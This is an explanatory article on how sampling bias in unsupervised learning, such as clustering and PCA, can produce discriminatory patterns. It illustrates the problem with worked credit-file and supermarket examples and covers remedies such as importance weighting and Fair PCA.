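# Sampling bias in unsupervised learning and the discrimination it can cause

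## Basic ideas of unsupervised learning, sampling and discrimination

Unsupervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program finds structure in data that haven't been labeled with correct answers. Banks, shops, hospitals and government agencies use it to sort people into groups, summarize long records in a few numbers and pick out unusual cases. The models behind chatbots and image search get much of their training in a closely related way. If some people are missing from the data or underrepresented, part of the structure the program finds will reflect how the records were collected. Decisions based on that part can leave people worse off, even if nobody intended the harm or knew about it.

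### Learning with and without labels

A supermarket with a loyalty card might have a database with one row per customer and a few hundred columns, such as last year's spending on bread and wine, the usual hour of shopping, and the branch. The manager wants to predict which customers will give up the card. She adds a column to the records of past customers, with "yes" for those who gave it up within a year and "no" for the rest, and trains a program to predict that column from the others. This is supervised learning, and the added column is called the label. The obvious measure of success is how often the program predicts the label correctly for customers who were not in the training data.

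Without the label column, the manager is doing unsupervised learning. She can still analyze the table in many ways, which fall into four groups.

- Dimension reduction replaces the few hundred columns with a handful of new ones while losing as little as possible. Two numbers per customer are enough to draw everyone as a dot on a chart. If the program then tries to restore the full record from those two numbers, the distance between the restored record and the original is the reconstruction error.
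- Clustering sorts the customers into groups whose members shop alike.
- Anomaly detection gives each customer a score for how unusual their shopping is.
- Self-supervised models train on a puzzle made from the data themselves, such as hiding one item in a basket and guessing it from the rest. Language models do this with words, and some image models learn to match pictures to captions.

Stanford's course notes *Unsupervised learning* list low-dimensional representations and meaningful groupings among the field's goals, and say that statisticians sometimes call this work exploratory data analysis. Some researchers treat self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a hidden part of the data, as a separate field because the hidden part works much like a label. But no person supplied that label or decided what the model should learn about people in the process.

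Unsupervised learning often produces a representation, also called an embedding, which is a list of numbers for each customer. Similar customers get similar lists. Usually somebody then uses the representation to build a downstream system, which may be a classifier, a ranking or a rule, such as one for who gets a discount.

### What changes when nobody states a question

A supervised model predicts a stated label, so reviewers can check its errors for bias. If the label is "will leave", they can check whether the model is wrong more often about pensioners than about students. Without labels, there are no wrong answers to count. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, point out that the vast majority of fairness criteria refer to outcome labels, which leaves it unclear what a "fair" unsupervised representation would be. *Incorporating Fairness Constraints into Archetypal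 Analysis* (2025) also says that fairness in unsupervised learning has been neglected, and notes that steps such as dimension reduction often come before a supervised model. A problem introduced at that stage is therefore present before the more familiar checks begin.

A further difficulty, and the most important one for unforeseen discrimination, is ruling out unacceptable patterns in advance. Suppose the supermarket's clustering program returns a group of customers who buy no pork or alcohol and spend heavily in the days before Eid. Nobody asked the program to find Muslims or wrote a rule to prevent it. To write such a rule, the manager would have had to list the unacceptable patterns before she knew which patterns the table contained.

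Most technical remedies require someone to name the groups first. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) reviews methods that hide a sensitive attribute from a representation or even out the reconstruction error between groups, and notes that all of them take the groups as given. A label-free audit tries to avoid this step by searching for badly treated subgroups without any data on ethnicity, sex or similar attributes. A subgroup here is any set of people picked out by one or more features, such as women over 60 who shop at one particular branch.

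### Who is in the sample

The target population is the people on whom an organisation will use the system. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the sample and that population, caused by how records enter the sample. A random sample of a thousand townspeople will differ a little from the town by chance, and a larger sample shrinks that difference. But if the supermarket wants to plan services for the whole town and has data only on cardholders, collecting data on ten times as many cardholders will not remove the bias.

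The most common form of sampling bias is under-representation, where a group's share of the sample is smaller than its share of the target population. If 30% of a town's adults are over 65 but only 12% of a shop's cardholders are, the card data under-represent the town's older people. A sample can also be biased when each group's share is correct, for instance if the only older people with a card are those fit enough to walk to the shop.

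In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe typical ways that sampling bias arises. Data from smartphone apps can underrepresent poorer and older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Medical records for a condition may cover only the patients who were considered ill enough to need further tests. Data that represent Boston well may be a poor match for Indianapolis, or for Boston thirty years later. The same dataset can therefore be sound for one use and skewed for another, and calling it "representative" means little without naming the population it represents. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, is severely skewed for a product sold worldwide, because about 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

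A model can also work badly for a small group even when the sample is representative. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, it makes up about 5% of such a sample, which leaves the model little data on that group to learn from. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" for both this problem and a skewed sample. It is better to distinguish them because, although extra records from the minority may ease either problem, only a skewed sample misrepresents the population.

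### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex, on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination. Organisations often leave these attributes out of their data, but this rarely prevents discrimination because of proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about a protected attribute. The supermarket's data has no column for religion, but the columns for pork, wine and the date can together indicate a customer's religion.

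Bingham and colleagues tested how much unsupervised representations reveal about sensitive attributes, such as age and income, that were left out of the training data. They used answers to the World Values Survey from five countries and a set of American census records. On these they trained a self-organising map, a grid of model records in which each person is assigned to the most similar record and neighbouring records come to resemble each other. They then checked whether people's positions on the map correlated with the withheld attributes. Along one axis the rank correlation reached 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Five more common methods reached at most 0.44, even when the researchers searched their outputs for the best direction. The 0.85 comes from a tool built to expose this kind of leakage, so it is probably a poor guide to how much an ordinary analysis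 reveals.

Even a modest correlation can matter. The same paper shows that if an axis has correlation r with a two-valued attribute, and a share p of people have the attribute, the two groups' averages on that axis differ by |r| / √(p(1 − p)) standard deviations. With two equal groups, a correlation of 0.8 puts the averages 1.6 standard deviations apart, and a correlation of 0.44 puts them 0.88 apart. Any downstream system that ranks people along that axis will rank the groups differently.

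Proxies exist even in representative data, so none of this requires a skewed sample, but a skewed sample can add proxies that the population lacks. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that unrepresentative data may create spurious correlations between sensitive characteristics and whatever is relevant to the task. Suppose most of the supermarket's older cardholders signed up at a single branch in a rich district. Age would then be correlated with buying expensive wine in the data, but not in the town as a whole. Wine would be a spurious feature, which is one that is correlated with the thing of interest in the sample but has no stable connection with it.

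### When a disparity is discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the National Law Review stresses that disparate impact can arise "even where there is no apparent discriminatory intent". Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives a standard example, a requirement that employees can lift 100 pounds, which applies to both sexes but excludes far more women than men. Patterns from unsupervised learning mostly raise concerns about indirect discrimination, because the data usually doesn't include the protected attribute.

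A common way to measure such a gap is the disparate impact ratio, the rate at which one group receives an outcome divided by the rate for everyone else. Say the supermarket sends a discount to 30 of its 200 customers over 65 and to 240 of the other 800:

Rates: 30 / 200 = 15% for the over-65s, and 240 / 800 = 30% for everyone else.
Ratio: 15% / 30% = 0.5.

Older customers get the discount half as often as other customers, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. For an unwelcome outcome, a ratio above 1 is the concern, as with the Dutch student-grant checks that disproportionately affected students with a migration background.

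The ratio measures a disparity but does not show whether it is lawful. That may depend on whether it can be justified. The lifting rule is legal if business necessity justifies it, and a warehouse may well have a better case than a call centre. European and British law likewise allow an organisation to justify an indirect disadvantage.

How strong the justification must be is disputed in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer need only show that a practice "is reasonable, useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose", while claimants must show that the specific practice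 directly caused the unequal outcomes and name an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. This would be hard for claimants to do when the "practice" is a cluster that nobody designed.

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. But it is part of a longer retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program describes a 2025 executive order telling all agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to scrap the EEOC guidelines had gone to the White House for review. By contrast, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that hiring tools built on data that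 do not sufficiently reflect all workers can shut out qualified people, and that the old legal question still applies to them: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

### Three causes of unfair results

Different faults can make a system's results unfair, and they need different repairs, which people often overlook when they blame "biased data" for any unfair result. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented engineers. The first has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's because it had too few women to learn from. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The second has a program that learned from human ratings of job candidates and scores women low. He also collects more records of women, but the program still scores them low, because it already had enough records and the ratings were biased against women.

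In their notation, a sampling function s picks n people out of a population of N, and two other functions, r and t, turn those people into recorded features and labels. Sampling bias is a fault in s. If the fault is in r or t, improving s only means that more people are measured in the same faulty way.

A sample can also accurately represent an unjust world. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and an image search that showed 5% women for "CEO" would have matched the facts. Whether it should do so is a question about values, which better sampling cannot answer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* states that a recorded difference between groups counts as historical bias only if one holds that the groups should not differ in that respect. It also notes that correlations created by unrepresentative data closely resemble those left by historical bias. An analyst often cannot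 tell the two apart from the dataset alone and needs outside information about the target population.

The remaining cause is a badly chosen prediction target. The best-documented example is a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied, with access to its inner workings, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American health systems used this supervised algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The developers left race out of the inputs. They trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, as a proxy for medical need.

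The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it was a poor measure of health, since at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year because of poorer access to care and probably also mistrust and doctors' attitudes, so an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate their needs.

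To measure the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of automatic qualifiers rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which overstates the effect of changing the label. When Obermeyer's team trained new models that differed only in their label, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a cost label and 26.7%, nearly double, under a label that counted active chronic conditions.

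According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health. The new target cut the bias by 86% on one measure, which adding more patients with the same cost label would not have done. The repair was possible because the system had a stated target that outsiders could inspect and dispute. An unsupervised model has no such target, but its makers still decide which features to record and what counts as similar, and those choices can go wrong in much the same way.

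## How a sample creates patterns that the population does not have

People seldom have equal chances of entering a dataset. Someone who is often ill has more hospital records than someone who is healthy, and a person without internet access leaves little text online. If the chance of entering depends on two traits at once, the dataset will usually contain a link between them that doesn't exist in the target population, and an unsupervised learning algorithm will detect that link.

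### The selection formula

Let x stand for a person's features, such as their district and whether they have an unpaid bill. P(x) is the share of the target population with those features, and P(selected | x) is the chance that such a person enters the dataset. Bayes' rule then gives the share of the dataset with those features:

P(x | selected) = P(selected | x) × P(x) / P(selected)

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) uses this rule to relate the observed distribution to the true one. The last term, P(selected), is the share of the whole population that enters the dataset, so it is the same for everyone. If P(selected | x) is also the same for everyone, the dataset matches the population apart from random variation. Otherwise, people with an above-average chance of entering make up a larger share of the dataset than of the population.

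Most unsupervised methods work by making some average over the records as small as possible. Dimension reduction does this with the reconstruction error, many clustering methods with the distance from each record to the centre of its cluster, and language models with a penalty for wrong guesses at the next word. As the number of records grows, the average approaches

Σ P(x | selected) × loss(x)

where loss(x) is the error or penalty for a record with features x. P(x) does not appear on its own in this sum, so nothing in the calculation separates the structure of the population from the effects of selection. For a model that estimates how common each kind of record is, with the usual penalty of −log q(x) for an estimate q(x), the sum is smallest when q(x) equals P(x | selected). More records bring the model closer to that distribution, which is the wrong one if selection was uneven.

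*Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) gives an example from physics, in which a model learns from earlier simulations to propose which ones to run next. The earlier simulations cover some settings much more densely than others. Without a correction, the model can keep favouring the oversampled settings.

### A false link between a district and unpaid bills

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 live in district D. Exactly 10% of adults have an unpaid bill, both in D and elsewhere. A credit agency opens a record for everyone with an unpaid bill. It opens a record for other people only when they apply for a loan. Of these other people, 10% in D and 50% elsewhere have applied.

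| | People in the town | Chance of entering the file | People in the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, unpaid bill | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| D, no unpaid bill | 1,800 | 10% | 180 |
| Elsewhere, unpaid bill | 800 | 100% | 800 |
| Elsewhere, no unpaid bill | 7,200 | 50% | 3,600 |

The file includes 380 residents of D, and 200 of them (52.6%) have an unpaid bill. For everyone else in the file, the figure is 800 of 4,400 (18.2%). The correlation between living in D and having an unpaid bill is zero in the town but 0.23 in the file, even though every record is accurate. A clustering program could easily put D addresses and unpaid bills in the same group, and a landlord who relied on that group would turn away reliable tenants.

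A city of a million people with the same proportions and rules would produce a file a hundred times as large, but D's figure would still be about 52.6%. Chance typically moves that figure by about 2.6 percentage points with 380 records from D, but by only about a quarter of a point with 38,000, so the false link would look more certain in the larger file.

*How to be fair?* (2024) gives a general rule for the size of the distortion. Within a group, uneven selection multiplies the odds of an outcome by the ratio of the selection rate for people with the outcome to the rate for people without it. The odds of having an unpaid bill are 1 to 9 throughout the town. In D the ratio is 100% / 10% = 10, so the odds in the file are 10 to 9. Elsewhere the ratio is 2, so the odds in the file are 2 to 9.

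### Too few records, or records drawn unevenly

D is also under-represented, with 8% of the file and 20% of the town, but under-representation alone would not have produced the false link. Suppose the agency had instead recorded 10% of D's residents and 50% of everyone else, regardless of whether they had an unpaid bill. D would have made up 4.8% of the file, with 20 people who had an unpaid bill and 180 who did not. The share of D with an unpaid bill would still have been 10%, as in the town. Selection that depends only on the group changes the group's share of the file but not the pattern within the group, though fewer records make that pattern harder to measure.

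Researchers use "sampling bias" loosely for several of these problems. Zhioua and Binkytė (2023), in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, proposed two narrower terms. They write Disc for the gap between two groups in some measure of a model's accuracy, such as the false positive rate, and define

SSB(m) = Disc(m records) − Disc(unlimited records)

URB(m₀, m₁) = Disc(m₀ and m₁ records from the two groups) − Disc(groups in their population proportions)

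Sample size bias (SSB) is the effect of sampling too few records with the groups in the right proportions, and underrepresentation bias (URB) is the effect of sampling the groups in the wrong proportions. Neither term covers the credit agency's uneven selection within D.

Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a larger study, *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, using five kinds of classifier and three standard datasets on American incomes, reoffending and the Dutch census. To measure sample size bias, they drew 30 samples at each of many sizes (from 10 to 2,000 records in the reoffending data), trained a model on each sample and averaged the gaps. To measure underrepresentation bias, they kept the training set at 1,000 records and varied one group's share from under 1% to over 99%.

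Both effects were largest in extreme samples. In versions of the data where 90% of the privileged group and 10% of the other group had the good outcome, small or lopsided samples made the gap look smaller than it was. The error from small samples reached 0.38 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. The models made little use of the sensitive attribute when they had few records and relied on it more as the data grew. Where the two groups had equal outcomes, lopsided samples widened the gap instead. Measures that combine both kinds of error, such as the overall error rate, changed less than the others.

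The same team tested the usual advice to collect more data on the smaller group. They started with 100 men and 2 women from the Dutch census and added women at random until there were 100 of each. The gap grew on every measure but one. It shrank when they added only women with good outcomes. Choosing records by outcome is an uneven selection within a group, and it helped here because it offset an inequality already in the data. In the credit file, the same type of selection creates an inequality where there was none.

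Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, also found that missing records mattered less than distorted ones. They removed 20%, 80% and then all of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data and tested the models on unaltered data. They measured the gap between groups in how often a model recognised people who really had the good outcome. Even with the group entirely absent, the gap rose significantly in only two of eight comparisons. In the income data, removing all the women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners raised it as much, and relabelling all of them raised it to 0.55.

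Switching a label and leaving out a loan applicant both change how common an outcome appears to be within a group. The experiment therefore suggests that uneven selection within a group is more dangerous than under-representation, although Ceccon and colleagues did not test that kind of selection directly. Both teams studied supervised classifiers, so the size of the effects they found is a poor guide to the size of effects in clustering or dimension reduction.

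### Berkson's paradox

The false link in the credit file is an example of Berkson's paradox, in which selection on two traits makes them appear related. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) showed that two illnesses can be associated among hospital patients even if they are unrelated in the general population. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that selects for academic and sporting ability. A pupil who is poor at sport probably got in by being good academically, so the two abilities are negatively correlated within the school even if they are almost unrelated outside it. Epidemiologists call admission a collider because both abilities affect it.

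The link can also be positive, as in the credit file. For two traits that are unrelated in the population, the selection formula gives the odds ratio in the file, where 1 means no link:

(rate with both traits × rate with neither) / (rate with only the first × rate with only the second)

For living in D and having an unpaid bill, this is (100% × 50%) / (10% × 100%) = 5. Griffith and colleagues point out that no link appears if the two traits' effects on selection multiply exactly. If only 20% of D's residents with unpaid bills had entered the file, D's selection rates would have been a fifth of the rates elsewhere, both for people with unpaid bills and for people without them. Of the 220 people from D in the file, 40 (18.2%) would have had unpaid bills, the same share as elsewhere. Real selection rates will rarely fit this pattern exactly, so an analyst should expect some false link but may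 not be able to guess its direction.

### How real data become skewed

Many datasets contain only people who have had contact with an agency. In *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) note that American health records depend on how sick people are, but also on their money, transport and distance from a clinic. In their invented example, gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated among 10,000 patients. Among the 1,427 who visit the rheumatology clinic, patients with gout are 0.11 times as likely as the others to have rheumatoid arthritis, so gout appears to protect against it.

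Real records can mislead just as badly. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (Ueland, Basnet and colleagues, 2026) compared patients with and without a tear in the rotator cuff, a group of tendons in the shoulder. Type 1 diabetes was associated with more tears (odds ratio 1.78). When the researchers required a shoulder scan for both groups, the odds ratio fell to 0.75, as if diabetes prevented tears. Doctors order these scans for painful shoulders, and diabetes is probably associated with other causes of shoulder pain. Among patients without tears, about 4% of those scanned had type 1 diabetes, compared with 1% of those not scanned, while the share among patients with tears stayed near 3%. A researcher who required scans only to make the data more reliable would have reversed the result.

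Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers could get tested with mild symptoms, while most other people had to be seriously ill. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, studies based on those tests made it appear that working in health care protected people from severe disease.

Volunteer samples are also skewed. Griffith and colleagues describe volunteers as disproportionately educated, health-conscious and non-smoking, and *Breastfeeding, pregnancy, medicines, neurodevelopment, and population databases* adds that volunteer samples may lack poorer people and people with obesity. In a British symptom-tracking app, users who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report COVID-19. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs seemed mildly protective. The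 app's researchers found that uneven participation was enough to explain the association. People on these drugs may have worried more about their health, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to remember to report.

Web scraping, the automatic collection of pages and pictures, selects people by whether they publish, how much, in which language and how easily a program can find their pages. A prolific writer may contribute thousands of pages, while most people contribute none. Text filters then discard part of the collection. Hardly anyone could state P(selected | x) for such a dataset.

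Merging datasets can create false links even if each source is sound for its own purpose. Suppose an analyst combines records of 1,000 people with debts from an advice centre and 1,000 people without debts from a bank. Any difference between the two sources, from the age of their clients to the way their staff type dates, is then correlated with debt in the merged data. A merged set of COVID-19 X-rays had this fault. Decisions can also skew later data, for example if the agency checks D more often because of its own file.

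### Correcting the sample with weights

An analyst who knows the selection rates can undo much of this with importance weighting. Rearranging the selection formula gives

P(x) = P(x | selected) × P(selected) / P(selected | x)

Each record should therefore have the weight w(x) = P(selected) / P(selected | x). Since P(selected) is the same for everybody, the weight is proportional to 1 / P(selected | x). Someone with a 10% chance of entering the file represents ten people, nine of whom are missing from the file.

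In the credit file, people with an unpaid bill get weight 1, people without one get weight 10 in D and weight 2 elsewhere.

D has 2,000 people (200 × 1 + 180 × 10), of whom 200, or 10%, have an unpaid bill. Elsewhere there are 8,000 people (800 × 1 + 3,600 × 2), of whom 800, also 10%, have an unpaid bill.

Weighting the sample removes the false link. It requires no labels, because the analyst only replaces each average in the learning procedure with a weighted one. *Learning Where to Simulate* corrects its simulation model this way, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) weights recordings of brain cells to estimate how many independent dimensions their activity has.

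In practice, the selection rates are usually unknown. An analyst who has a random sample of the target population can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish the file's records from the sample's, provided the sample includes the traits that drove selection. Suppose the agency knew only that 20% of the town lives in D, and weighted its file to match. D's unpaid-bill rate would remain 52.6%, because all of D's records would have the same weight. The estimate for the whole town would rise from 20.9% to 25.1%, further from the true rate of 10%.

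Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, used weighting to estimate a medical model's error in a target population from a skewed sample when only some causes of selection were known. In synthetic data, weighting by the known causes alone underestimated the error in 71% of tasks, compared with about half for an unbiased method, so it tended to make models look safer than they were. The average underestimate was smaller when they simulated selection from real health records.

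Their alternative calculates a pessimistic upper limit on the error, which held in 97% of the tasks with health records. The analyst must still identify some causes of selection and know the population averages of the other candidate causes. The method also applies to supervised models, whose error has a clear definition.

Even correct weights can be too large to be useful. Suppose each of D's residents without an unpaid bill had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the credit file. On average, 1.8 of them would be in it, each with a weight of 1,000. If one entered, the weighted estimate of D's unpaid-bill rate would be 16.7%, and if three did, it would be 6.3%. About one time in six, none of them would enter, and the estimate would be 100%.

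*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) says that weighting lowers bias but raises variance, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the errors can become excessively large when selection is strong. In the health-record tests of Liu and colleagues, weighting by known causes had a design effect of 11.8, so about 12,000 weighted records gave only as much precision as roughly 1,000 unweighted ones. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias.

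Weighting cannot account for people who had no chance of selection, because calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. If D's residents never applied for loans, the file would hold 200 people from D, all with unpaid bills, and contain no information about the other 1,800. Weighting can correct for selection on a collider when the analyst knows the selection rates and everyone has some chance of entering, as the credit file shows, so Weiskopf and colleagues go too far in calling such selection a fatal error that later adjustment cannot fix. But someone who has only a clinic's records rarely knows those rates, and people who never see a doctor have no records to weight. Griffith and colleagues therefore consider it best to address the problem when designing the study, by choosing a suitable sampling method.

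## How small groups lose out in dimension reduction and clustering

In the credit file, under-representation alone left the pattern within district D intact, but it can do more damage in dimension reduction and clustering. The analyst allows only a few columns or clusters, and the program picks the ones that minimize the average error. A group with few records hardly affects that average, so the result that minimizes it can still fit the group badly.

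### Principal component analysis

The most common method of dimension reduction is principal component analysis (PCA). Suppose the supermarket wants to replace several columns with a single number per customer. PCA subtracts each column's average, then looks for the combination of columns from which it can best restore the full records. If xᵢ is a customer's record and x̂ᵢ the restored version, PCA minimises the total squared reconstruction error:

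Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

To keep more than one number per customer, PCA finds several such combinations at right angles to each other. The total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is fixed, and whatever PCA does not keep becomes error, so minimising the error means keeping as much variance as possible. In practice, the program calculates a covariance matrix, a table of how much each column varies and how each pair of columns varies together, and keeps the directions with the most variance.

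If groups A and B have the same averages and make up shares q_A and q_B of the records, the covariance matrix of the whole dataset is

Σ_pooled = q_A Σ_A + q_B Σ_B

Each group therefore counts in proportion to its share of the sample, whatever its share of the target population. (If the averages differ, the gap between them adds variance of its own, and PCA may keep a direction that mostly separates the two groups.)

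Suppose the supermarket records what each customer spends on meat and on fish. Both groups spend the same on average, and within each group the two amounts are uncorrelated. A's customers differ from one another mostly in what they spend on meat, and B's in what they spend on fish.

| | Variance in meat spending | Variance in fish spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 4 | 1 |
| Group B | 1 | 9 |

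With B at 10% of the sample, the pooled variance is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 for meat and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 for fish, so one-dimensional PCA keeps meat and discards fish. Each group's average error is its variance in the discarded column, which is 1 for A and 9 for B. B's customers look much alike in the reduced data, though they differ more than A's do. If the shop tailors its offers to the meat column alone, they will suit B's customers poorly.

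If B's share is p, the pooled variances are 4 − 3p for meat and 1 + 8p for fish, so PCA switches to fish only when p exceeds 3/11, or about 27%. A's error is then 4 and B's is 1. A modest sampling bias can therefore change which variable PCA keeps. If B makes up 30% of the town but 25% of cardholders, PCA on the whole town would keep fish, while PCA on the cardholders keeps meat and raises B's error from 1 to 9. Weighting the records to match the town would fix this if the sample is wrong only in the groups' shares. But if B is 10% of the town, PCA keeps meat even with a perfect sample, and B's error is still 9.

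### Equal numbers are not always enough

Collecting equal numbers from each group can still leave one group with a larger error. In the supermarket example, equal numbers give pooled variances of 2.5 for meat and 5 for fish, so PCA keeps fish and A's error is four times B's. Equal numbers favour B here because its records vary more.

In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in photographs. They applied PCA to Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of pictures of well-known people, each made up of 1,764 pixel values. The average reconstruction error was higher for women than for men, and at 20 dimensions the gap was as large as 10% of the total error. Women's faces still had the higher error when the researchers averaged results over 20 samples of 1,000 faces, drawn so that men and women were equally likely to appear.

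Their equal-sampling test measured raw error, so part of the gap may be because the women's pictures in this collection are harder to compress under any projection. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) examined other face collections, with the same number of people and pictures for each sex. Men's pictures there needed more dimensions than women's to keep the same percentage of the variation, so women's faces aren't harder to compress in general. An analyst can't tell in advance which group will lose out, so it makes sense to calculate the error for each group separately.

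### Fair PCA

One remedy would be to run PCA separately for each group. But the resulting numbers would mean different things for different customers, and Samadi and colleagues add that separate models for different groups raise legal and ethical concerns. They instead keep a single projection and change its objective. A group's excess error is its average error under the shared projection minus the lowest average error it could have had with a projection of its own. Fair PCA chooses the shared projection that solves

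minimise max(excess error of A, excess error of B)

The subtraction matters because some groups are hard to compress under any projection. Suppose every projection gave A an error of 5, while a good one would give B an error of 0. A rule that minimised the worst raw error would allow an error of 5 for both groups, which hurts B without helping A.

Each excess is an average over the group's own members, so the group's share of the sample does not appear in the objective. Under-representation then matters only because fewer records give a less reliable estimate of how the group varies. Uneven selection within a group still distorts the result.

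With two groups, the best solution always gives both the same excess error. For meat and fish, Fair PCA would choose a mixture of the two columns that gives each group an error of about 3.2, compared with 1 for A and 9 for B under ordinary PCA. The average over all customers would rise from 1.8 to 3.2, which is a large increase, though the example is extreme. In the face pictures, the shared excess error was roughly midway between men's and women's under ordinary PCA, so Fair PCA reduced the error for women but increased it for men.

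The first algorithm for Fair PCA sometimes needed one more dimension than the user had asked for, and took at most 10 to 15 times as long as ordinary PCA. Neither is much of an obstacle now. *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (Shen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that solves the two-group problem directly and took at most about 85% longer than ordinary PCA. *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition* (Pelegrina and Duarte, 2022) uses a simpler search over one setting to narrow the gap between the groups' raw errors, and reports a very small loss of overall accuracy on both balanced and unbalanced data.

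An analyst who wants fewer dimensions still has to start again, because the best fair summary in five dimensions need not be part of the best one in ten. Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025), in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, avoided this by choosing the fair directions one after another. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, their method gave more even errors for men and women than ordinary PCA, with a similar overall error.

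### Fair PCA as a change of weights

A recent result links Fair PCA to the composition of the sample. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, studied a version that minimises

average error + λ × worst group's excess error

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on the worst-off group. They proved that, under a stated condition, the solution is exactly what ordinary PCA would produce if each group had a different weight. Only groups tied for the worst excess error can receive extra weight. The condition is that, in the reweighted data, the last direction PCA keeps must have strictly more variance than the first one it discards.

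Suppose now that B's customers differ mainly in how much they spend on meat and fish together, with a variance of 9 along that diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it. A is unchanged, and B is still 10% of the customers. The table shows the average errors for ordinary PCA with different weights on B.

| Weight given to B | A's error | B's error | Average over all customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (its actual share) | 1.06 | 3.86 | 1.34 |
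| 20% | 1.25 | 2.78 | 1.40 |
| 36% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Both groups could reach an error of 1 on their own, so the bottom row, where the errors are equal, is the Fair PCA solution. The table also illustrates the paper's result that the first improvements for the worst-off group usually raise the average error only slightly. Raising B's weight from 10% to 20% lowers B's error by 1.08 and raises the average by 0.06. The next reduction in B's error is about the same size but raises the average four times as much.

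The original meat and fish example fails the condition. At 3/11, the weight that would balance the groups, meat and fish have equal variance, so no direction is better than another for ordinary PCA. A small λ does not change the solution, which jumps from meat alone to the fair mixture when λ reaches about 0.24.

Importance weighting and Fair PCA can thus both adjust B's weight, but for different reasons. Importance weighting corrects for sampling bias by setting the weight to B's share of the target population. Fair PCA chooses whatever weight evens out the excess errors, which is 36% in the table whether B makes up 2% of the town or 30%. So Fair PCA can protect an under-represented group, but it does not recover the structure of the population.

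### k-means clustering

K-means is probably the most widely used clustering method. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts with k random points called centres. It assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This is meant to minimise the total squared distance between records and their centres.

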